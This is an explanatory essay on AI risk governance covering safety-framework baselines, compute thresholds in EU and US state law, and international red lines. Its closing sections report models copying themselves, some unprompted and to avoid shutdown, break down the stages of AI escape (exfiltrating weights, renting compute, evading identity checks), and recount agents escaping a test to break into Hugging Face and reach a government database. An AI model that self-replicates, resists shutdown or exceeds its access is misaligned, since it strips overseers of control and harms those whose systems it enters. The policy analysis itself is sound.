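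By June 2025 Anthropic had a fixed 2023 baseline, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In the report, a developer first decides whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, and then whether the safeguards make the model acceptable to train or release. Anthropic applied the 2023 baseline to the first decision, but reserved the right to consider what competitors were doing when making the second.

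OpenAI makes the same split. It uses 2021 as the baseline for deciding whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. But when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence about rivals' safeguards. So a fixed year can ensure that a company calls a model dangerous and still leave open how much protection the company must provide.

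### Clauses that refer to a rival's model

In October 2025, GovAI found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models, though their wording differed a good deal.

| Company | How other companies' models could matter, as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones |
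| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust recommended security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model is "critical" only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considers how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weights models |
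| Amazon | It asks whether a model adds materially to public research or existing tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision in their first frameworks. In February 2025 Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that sentence in September.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's actual conditions are stricter than that summary. The company must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support that claim. These conditions would restrain a company that took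 them seriously, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

Meta includes the comparison in its definition of danger. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Meta says it wants to avoid "over-ascribing risk" to a model just because it has a particular ability. That is reasonable when the ability makes no difference to what an attacker can do. But suppose Meta and another company release equally capable models, either of which would let a terrorist carry out an attack. Because the terrorist could use one model if the other were unavailable, Meta's definition, read literally, makes neither critical, even though the attack would be impossible if neither had been released. GovAI says it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

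This problem also arises in legal cases with several wrongdoers. GovAI imagines a worker who has worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator can say that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had taken precautions. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable.

### The case for comparing with current models

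If anyone can already download a model that explains how to do something dangerous, another company may prevent very little harm by blocking the same explanation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats the added risk of an open model as minimal if the model only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Safeguards are also a burden, as Anthropic found with ASL-3, and a careful developer may have to bear it alone.

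The Frontier Model Forum adds two objections to a standard that never changes. First, without common rules for the industry, a company could not sustain such a standard while others proceeded with weaker safeguards. The Forum's members would benefit from looser standards, but this is what happened to Anthropic's promise to pause. Second, dangers change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper or vaccines improve, a comparison with 2021 is out of date.

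However, a company can answer the second objection without counting its rivals' models. Anthropic's 2023 policy left rivals' language models out of its baseline but still allowed a model to drop to a lower safety level if defenses improved or dangerous information became more widely available. A baseline can therefore account for changes in the world without letting one AI company use another's models to justify its own.

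The argument is strongest when an ability is freely available in a model that nobody can recall, and much weaker when the rival's model is only somewhat similar. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm could follow, because users can later fine-tune an open model and further weaken its protections.

### Every developer can make the same argument

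When a company lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weak, it changes the market in which the next company chooses its own safeguards. GovAI warns that the least responsible developer can end up setting the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this but may not prevent it, since every developer could keep that promise by being only slightly more protective than the most careless one.

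*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers what would happen if companies counted the systems they expected competitors to build as part of the baseline. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to be reckless. Anthropic's 2024 clause came close to counting such systems, because it covered a rival that was only "on track" to pass a threshold.

GovAI also doubts that a company could establish the facts the argument depends on. The company would have to show that its rival's model had crossed a threshold, that the rival lacked equivalent safeguards, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Companies struggle to establish whether even their own models have crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Rivals may keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who tests a model cannot see everything that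 protects it. A company under commercial pressure is also likely to overrate a rival's abilities and underrate the rival's safeguards.

Even with perfect information, the total risk would often rise. Misuse would stay at the same level only if criminals knew about the riskier model, could switch to it easily, and gained no advantage from using both models together. In practice, some will use the best-known product, or may be unable to run an open model on their own computers. GovAI also thinks using both models would probably help them, because different models have different strengths.

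Other harms grow with the number of risky models or the number of people who use them. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault exposes more patients. GovAI gives a similar example for loss of control. If each of two models has a 1% chance of causing such an event, the combined chance is almost 2%. The post-AI argument therefore works best for misuse by a well-informed attacker who can easily get the other model. It hardly applies to accidents or to models acting on their own, yet OpenAI's clause can apply in any of the areas OpenAI tracks, including AI self-improvement.

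### Reporting both figures

A developer can use different baselines for different purposes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts that comparing a new model with other available models could be valuable when a company decides on a particular release. It also warns that, because more models appear every year, using existing ones as the baseline could easily let the overall risk grow exponentially. Publishing comparisons with both a fixed year and the latest models would keep the information useful for release decisions and make that growth visible.

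In the weapon example, the company would report an increase of eight points since 2021 and one point over the current market. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that no action was needed. Together, the figures suggest that one company can achieve little by holding back its model, but rules covering all the companies could achieve a great deal. Anthropic's 2024 escape clause followed the same logic by tying weaker safeguards to a public case for regulation.

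Anthropic's Risk Reports come close to this. Zvi Mowshowitz describes them as meant to be candid even about a model that is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little risk beyond that of models competitors have already released. But ratings such as "low" and "very low" are hard to compare from one year to the next.

Disclosure alone also doesn't settle what a company should do when the larger figure becomes alarming. If nobody has decided beforehand how much total risk is too much, a developer can publish eight points this year and twelve the next and keep releasing models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safeguards as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check. That would discourage any one company from falling behind, but all of them could still become less careful together.

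### Testing people without modern AI

A pre-AI figure also becomes harder to measure every year. In studies of whether a model helps novices, the control group usually has internet search. Testers can withhold the chatbot from this group, but AI-written text now appears in search results and on ordinary web pages, so they cannot easily recreate the internet of 2021. An archive of old pages would help, though it would not work like a live search engine.

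The participants have changed too. A biology student in 2026 may have learned laboratory methods from a chatbot and would bring that knowledge into a control group meant to work without AI. This would make the tested model look less useful than it is. Another student may have relied on AI for so long that they search and read less well without it, which would make the model look more useful. OpenAI has the same difficulty with its 2024 baseline, since researchers hired in 2026 have no record of how they worked at OpenAI two years earlier.

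An alternative is to estimate the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* breaks a possible disaster into steps and estimates how likely each would be without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review. It then estimates how AI would change those probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small business. Its baseline assumes no significant use of AI or benefit from it, and the marginal risk is the risk that would be added if every attacker in the scenario used AI fully.

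This approach avoids the contaminated control group, but the historical data also become outdated. Records of recent cyberattacks include some in which criminals used AI, and older records describe attacks on defenses that companies have since replaced. Experts have to adjust for both problems and can disagree about how much.

The estimates also concern a slightly different question from OpenAI's. The world of 2021 and today's world without AI were once nearly the same baseline, but they diverge as other technology changes. If a novice succeeds in 2026 partly because equipment has become cheaper, comparing the result with 2021 overstates AI's contribution. Today's world without AI is the better baseline for isolating what AI has added, but nobody can observe it. Conditions in 2021 are at least on record, and a developer that tested control groups early can keep using their results if it also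 kept the tasks and scoring rules.

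## Training-compute limits written into law

Legislators who wanted to single out the most powerful AI models avoided most of these measurement problems by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. The EU, California and New York each have a law with such a limit, and the US federal government had one for about fifteen months. These are the most exactly specified thresholds in AI policy. The 2023 open letter called for a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which left people to argue about how to compare two systems. A limit of 10²⁵ operations avoids that argument, but the kind of model that exceeds the limit has changed a good deal since legislators chose it.

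### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of operations that computers perform to train a model. The EU's AI Act measures it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are mostly multiplications and additions of numbers with a fractional part. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a week, and more in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed.

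An outsider can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Models process text in fragments called tokens. For each token, each of the model's parameters takes part in about six operations: a multiplication and an addition when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

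6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same figure. That figure is nearly four times the EU's limit and a little over a third of the American limit of 10²⁶.

This calculation is easy because Meta published both numbers. Many leading developers don't publish theirs, so Epoch often has to infer training compute from a model's benchmark scores. On models whose compute Epoch knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether a model exceeds the threshold, though its developer usually can.

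People also disagree about which operations to count. A recital in the AI Act includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest stage, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the compute and many companies may fine-tune the same model. California and New York count the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The choice seldom mattered in 2024, but developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so the choice could now determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

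### What crossing a line triggers

These rules mostly require developers to test models above the compute threshold, protect them and disclose information. None of the rules bans such models, unlike proposals to ban listed capabilities.

| Rule | Line | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
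| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security for the weights and the results of safety tests |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | 10²⁶ | Much the same as California |

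In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. The developer may contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results, but its duties continue while the Commission decides (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

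The American executive order set its main threshold, 10²⁶ operations, above the training compute of every model that existed at the time. Heim and Koessler wrote that no developer had officially reported a model over that threshold by July 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. xAI released Grok-3 the next month, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The order covered training still in progress, so it could have applied to Grok-3 before it was revoked.

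California and New York kept the federal threshold of 10²⁶ operations and require large developers above it to publish and follow a safety framework, but each developer still defines the capability thresholds in its own framework. The amended New York text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also requires companies to publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This would expose many of the unannounced revisions that Zhu found, but only if companies admit that the changes are material.

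New York's definition of catastrophic risk also contains something close to a pre-AI baseline. It excludes information a model provides if people could get much the same information from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't defend its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information, but it could cite a public web page, possibly even one written by a chatbot.

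### How many models are above the lines

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported using more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Outside estimates put a few others above that threshold, including GPT-4. By mid-2025, Epoch had identified 33 such models worldwide and could not rule out 22 more. It estimated that only Grok-3 and, much more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 were above 10²⁶ FLOP.

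In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, Epoch projects that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, and warns that such numbers could strain regulators.

Even well-informed people have misjudged how close models are to the legal limits. Llama 3.1 405B had already reached more than a third of California's limit in 2024, and Epoch estimates that Grok-3 is over it. Yet Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets the limit and places it several orders of magnitude above the current generation. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, which would give outsiders something better than estimates for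 the European market.

### The same number, a different model

The most predictable change comes from better training methods, which let a developer get the same ability from less computing. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* reports that efficiency often doubles every 16 months. Anthropic's illustration of a normal year is much faster, with training methods becoming three times as efficient. Suppose a model needed exactly 10²⁵ operations to train in July 2024, when the EU published the AI Act. The table shows how many operations a developer would need later to train an equally capable model.

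| Time since July 2024 | If efficiency doubles every 16 months | If efficiency triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 32 months | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 × 10²³ |
| 48 months | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ |

At either rate, developers could soon match a model that only just fell under the rules in 2024 while using too little compute for the new model to be covered. At the faster rate, the compute needed to match it would fall close to 10²³ floating-point operations by July 2028. The Commission uses that much lower number as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose.

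Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, and they placed the frontier of 2024 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. At that pace, the frontier would be between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ by 2026. The EU's threshold would then be far below the leading models and would cover many that nobody considers advanced. Computing also gets cheaper. On Heim and Koessler's figures, a 10²⁶ run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost less than $20 million in 2028, so smaller companies could reach the threshold.

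Over time, a fixed training-compute threshold starts to miss models as capable as those it was written to catch, while covering a growing number of models that are well behind the leaders. If regulators are worried about a certain level of ability, they should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If they mainly want to watch the newest models, whose abilities nobody understands yet, they should raise it.

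Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run by letting it do more computing when it answers a question, for instance by having it reason at length or try many answers and choose the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that current thresholds don't count this extra computing. Heim and Koessler accepted that improvements made after pre-training could be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained on half the EU's limit could perform like one trained on 10²⁶ operations.

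Distillation is even harder for a compute limit to handle. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student may come close to the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a student that stays below 10²⁵ operations, but adds that the EU could still classify it as a systemic risk based on other evidence. California and New York have no such alternative, so a foundation model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is outside their definitions however dangerous it is.

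New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and also models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million (Mondaq, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The final version uses California's definition instead (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The change weakened the law by dropping the distillation clause, but it also extended the law to models that cost $100 million or less to train. Heim and Koessler estimate that a model just over 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, so the original version would not have covered it.

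Companies that adapt someone else's model raise a similar problem. Under the Commission's guidelines, as summarized in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU's systemic-risk limit. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, so hardly any company that fine-tunes a large model would reach the one-third threshold, even if it removed the model's safeguards.

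### A filter or a measure of danger

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) concludes that compute thresholds as governments had written them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Hooker found it striking that no deployed model met the executive order's criteria. She took this to mean that the order rested on a belief about future models and did little to audit the harm that existing ones might be doing. At the time, Hooker headed the research lab of Cohere, which trains language models and so had an interest in how governments regulate them.

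Heim and Koessler agree with much of this. They argue that more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, that fewer errors tend to mean greater ability, and that greater ability tends to mean more risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, so compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". They defend it only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine, with safeguards then based on tests of what each model can do. Other regulators use similar filters. The EU, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

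Compute works as a legal threshold because developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, when there is no model to test. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Developers also cannot easily evade the threshold by using less compute, because with the same methods this produces a worse model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives this ease of use as the main reason laws rely on compute despite its faults.

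This is a convincing reply to the objection that compute does not measure danger. It also answers Hooker's point about the executive order, because a government that wants warning of unfamiliar abilities has to look at models larger than the current ones. The American rules mostly used compute as Heim and Koessler recommend. The EU goes further by requiring developers of models above the threshold to reduce risks, but it lets them argue that their model should not be covered.

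The defense is weaker for models the filter misses, since regulators may never examine them. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and ability to loosen gradually, and doubted that improvements after pre-training would let a model skip several generations. Within months, OpenAI released o1, which does much of its computation while answering a user. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* treats o1 as a challenge to the whole approach, and adds that developers may learn to spread training across many sites, which could make training harder for outsiders to check.

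Still, o1 probably would not have fallen below the EU's threshold. Epoch thinks OpenAI built it on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, whose training compute Epoch estimates at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers usually apply their best methods to their largest models, so a compute limit still covers the leading companies. It is much less likely to cover a small developer that uses those methods a year or two later on a model below the limit. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledge that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

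### Who can move the line

Developers cannot change any of these limits themselves, whereas Anthropic changed its own threshold for automated research three times between February and July 2026 without needing outside agreement. To change the EU's threshold, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that either the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block. The Commission must do this when necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*).

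That wording could build a shifting baseline into the law. The Act ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the 10²⁵ threshold is a practical proxy for that moving standard. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the set of covered models may change as technology advances and society adapts. Society's adaptation is a good reason to release a model from the rules. But if the Commission raises the threshold merely to keep up with the leading companies, a model will stop counting as a systemic risk because stronger ones exist, even if it is as dangerous as before.

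California's procedure is slower because the California Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, and the legislature has to pass another law to adopt it. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes an annual review in which the department considers, among other things, whether outsiders could verify a new definition and whether a company could tell in advance that it was covered. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis. In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services will report every year from 2028 and may suggest amendments.

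The executive order had the easiest updating procedure but lasted the shortest time. It told the Secretary of Commerce to revise the technical conditions regularly, but a new president could cancel the whole order with a signature, without first showing that 10²⁶ was the wrong number. Employees and critics are likely to quote a company's promise back to it if the company abandons it, as Anthropic found, whereas a new president who cancels a predecessor's order has usually promised to do so.

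The EU's main threshold has been more stable. Legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, but the consolidated text of July 27 still has 10²⁵. The lower threshold, which appears only in guidance, was easier to change. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* records that the Commission raised it tenfold, from 10²² to 10²³, between its preliminary approach and the final guidelines of 2025. This change and New York's rewrite both came before their respective rules took effect, so neither released a developer from an existing duty.

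No developer has yet avoided one of these legal thresholds through the kind of argument OpenAI made about its own framework in February 2026. A developer would have less to dispute here, because the ambiguous wording is mostly in the definitions of what to count. Better training methods have changed what the thresholds mean more than legal arguments have. But these laws have had little testing. The Commission's enforcement powers are four months old, SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and New York's act has not yet taken effect.

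California's department must send the legislature its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. If the legislature keeps the 10²⁶ threshold, the law will cover more developers each year, although the revenue condition will exempt smaller developers from the law's heavier duties. To recommend a higher threshold, the department will need test results for the models that the law would no longer cover.

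## International red lines and the dispute over whether AI can copy itself

A compute limit set by one legislature binds only the developers within its jurisdiction. Since 2024, scientists and campaigners have asked governments to agree instead on red lines, which are things that no country would allow an AI system to do or allow anyone to do with one. Because red lines are defined by the danger itself, somebody has to decide whether a particular system has crossed one. That can be hard, as it has been with the red line on AI copying itself. In December 2024, researchers in Shanghai announced that two models had crossed it, and critics replied that the models had done nothing dangerous.

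### What scientists, companies and governments signed

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, produced a joint statement in Beijing. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, among them the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

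- be able to make copies of itself or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance"
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

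The signatories wanted researchers to turn these lines into practical tests before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems stayed within the lines, and countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. IDAIS took up enforcement at a later meeting in Venice. Participants there proposed that national safety authorities agree on emergency plans and model registration, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Governments have not adopted the five lines as a common standard, and the statement has mainly influenced later lists.

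At a summit in Seoul two months after the Beijing meeting, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, accepted the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below them. The companies chose their own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments, and were supposed to be able to check whether a model had breached them.

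The Seoul commitments led companies to write frameworks, and twelve had them by December 2025. The promise to stop has lasted less well, and Anthropic withdrew its version in February 2026. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) found it "chilling" that Google alone decided where to set its threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. They wanted governments, universities and civil society groups to help set thresholds as well as check them.

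Governments made their own promise in Seoul, where 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds and have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists two abilities that ministers thought could pose severe risks: helping people get chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, including through "autonomous replication and adaptation". China joined the discussions but did not sign. The Paris summit in February 2025 ended without shared thresholds.

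The most ambitious appeal came in September 2025, when more than 200 prominent people launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. By July 2026 more than 300 had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. They urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organizers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, gave examples of red lines but endorsed none, which made the call easier to sign but left diplomats the hardest task, choosing the lines.

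Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026, though they were paying more attention to AI. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 statements in that September's General Debate mentioned AI, compared with only five delegations four years earlier. The Security Council also held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and the United States and China made only a narrow deal on AI incidents. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was calling for common limits and independent verification. The Beijing signatories had asked for both two and a half years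 earlier.

### The Shanghai experiments

People worry about self-copying because a model that could spread to other computers might be impossible to switch off. The Beijing line covers a model making exact copies of itself or building new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two open-weights models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, each with about 70 billion parameters. They connected each model to software that let it operate a computer and told it to copy itself. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's in 9 of 10. Pan and colleagues concluded that AI had crossed the red line, even though OpenAI and Google had rated their own, stronger models at the lowest level of risk.

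In March 2025 the group reported that 11 of 32 systems had copied themselves, including one with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Some did so without explicit instructions, and in some cases to avoid a shutdown.

The dispute has mostly been about what these results mean. The models had access to their own files, which would be especially hard for a model from OpenAI or Anthropic to get because those companies guard their weights. Anyone can download the models that Fudan tested, so one more copy hardly changes the danger. The models also didn't have to pay for computers, break into any, or hide from anyone trying to remove them. Copying files and starting a program is routine work for a coding agent.

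The wording of the Beijing line lets both sides claim to be right.

| Word | Why the models crossed the line | Why they did not |
|---|---|---|
| "Able" | They made working copies in at least half of the first trials | They did it on a computer that researchers had prepared, and might fail anywhere else |
| "Assistance" (or "autonomous", in the Seoul wording) | Nobody helped them once a trial had begun | People had supplied the computer, the files and the software that let the model act |
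| "Approval" | A model that can copy itself on command has the skill to do so without permission | The researchers had approved of the copying, and usually ordered it |

The "and" in the requirement for human approval and assistance can be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, copying is acceptable only with both, so a model that copies itself unaided has crossed the line even if a human told it to. On the looser reading, a model crosses the line only if it has neither, so the first Fudan experiment doesn't show a crossing, because the researchers had asked for the copies. The Global Call's example refers only to "explicit human authorization", which makes the stricter reading harder to defend.

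The Fudan group has a reasonable case if the Beijing line is read literally. But the line is then a poor sign of danger, since computer worms were already spreading across networks without anyone's permission in the 1980s. Many experts evidently had something harder in mind. The Global Call's organizers cite a forecast, published by Google DeepMind in 2024, of when AI would be able to replicate and spread across the internet. The median answer was 2027. Someone who answered 2027 could accept every Fudan result and keep the same forecast.

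### Measuring the parts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a different kind of measurement in April 2025. The institute split replication into four stages: getting money and computing power, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, installing a copy elsewhere, and keeping that copy running. It built 65 tasks in 20 groups to test the skills involved.

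The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups, but in only 9 on the hardest versions. Models could rent computers online and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, though they were improving quickly. In December 2025 it reported that the success rate on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%.

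A model can score well on each of the four stages and still be unlikely to complete them all. If it succeeded at each stage 60% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would get through all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). However, an escaped model might be able to try many times, and a human accomplice could help it past the stage where it fails most often.

This approach is more informative than a single verdict because it shows which defenses still work. Identity checks by online services, for example, seem to be a real obstacle. The institute measured progress toward the red line but did not say what score would mean that a model had crossed it, and governments have not agreed on one.

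### Crossing a line during an argument about definitions

*Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, an essay from early 2026 on the forum LessWrong, argues that when a model reaches a proposed red line, developers repeatedly release the capability anyway and people debate whether it counts. People who propose red lines expect that everyone will notice when a model crosses one and that something will then change. The essay's main examples are help with chemical weapons, AI agents that act freely online, and self-replication.

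The essay's argument is strongest for chemical weapons, because Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold covers them but the company writes that it focuses mainly on biological risks. The suggestion that only talk followed is wrong for biological weapons, since both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards while they were still unsure whether their models had reached the threshold.

Online agents are a weaker example because none of the five Beijing lines forbids a model to use the internet. Developers did not cross an agreed line by allowing it. These agents are now ordinary products, and some let users switch off every request for approval, which would once have alarmed many people.

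On replication, the essay relies on Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests for autonomy. Those tests were about automating AI research, so they are relevant to the part of the Beijing line about AI improving itself or building its successors, but have little to do with AI escaping and spreading.

One reader replied that a model can do very well on benchmarks and still be far from dangerous enough to justify a red line. On this view, the early lists named weak signs of danger, so it is not scandalous that models passed them with little notice. The Fudan experiments fit this explanation well. Dropping a weak sign can be an honest correction, as it was with chess, but people can make the same excuse every time a model crosses a line. The excuse is more convincing if they name a harder sign in advance, such as a model that keeps copies of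 itself running while people try to remove them.

Karl von Wendt, who had written an earlier post about red lines, replied that past failures are a reason to work harder to agree on them, just as murders don't make criminal law pointless. The essay's author answered that each ignored line weakens the next, and that after enough of them, people might see even a deadly attack planned with AI as just another crossing. The author supports red lines backed by political force and wants governments at least to be able to monitor AI systems and shut them down.

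The Beijing line on cyberattacks has had a harder test outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, and a UN scientific panel later described how they had coordinated through an unauthorized message board. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Lawyers could dispute whether either case caused "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". This time, OpenAI did respond by pausing some of its training, and the Security Council met two months later. But they were reacting to the incidents, and would probably have done the same without the Beijing list.

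### Rules for AI systems and rules for people

The Global Call's organizers distinguish red lines on how people may use AI from red lines on what AI systems can do. Their examples of forbidden uses include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, and deceiving people into thinking a chatbot is human. Their examples of forbidden systems include models that help make weapons of mass destruction, replicate without authorization, or cannot be shut down immediately.

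Governments have agreed on much more about how AI may be used. The United States and China declared in 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a nonbinding recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and the EU bans some uses by law. To enforce a rule about use, an inspector has to find out what somebody did, which can be difficult, but doesn't have to measure what a model might be able to do. The rule also keeps its meaning as models improve, since a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons applies equally to weak and strong models.

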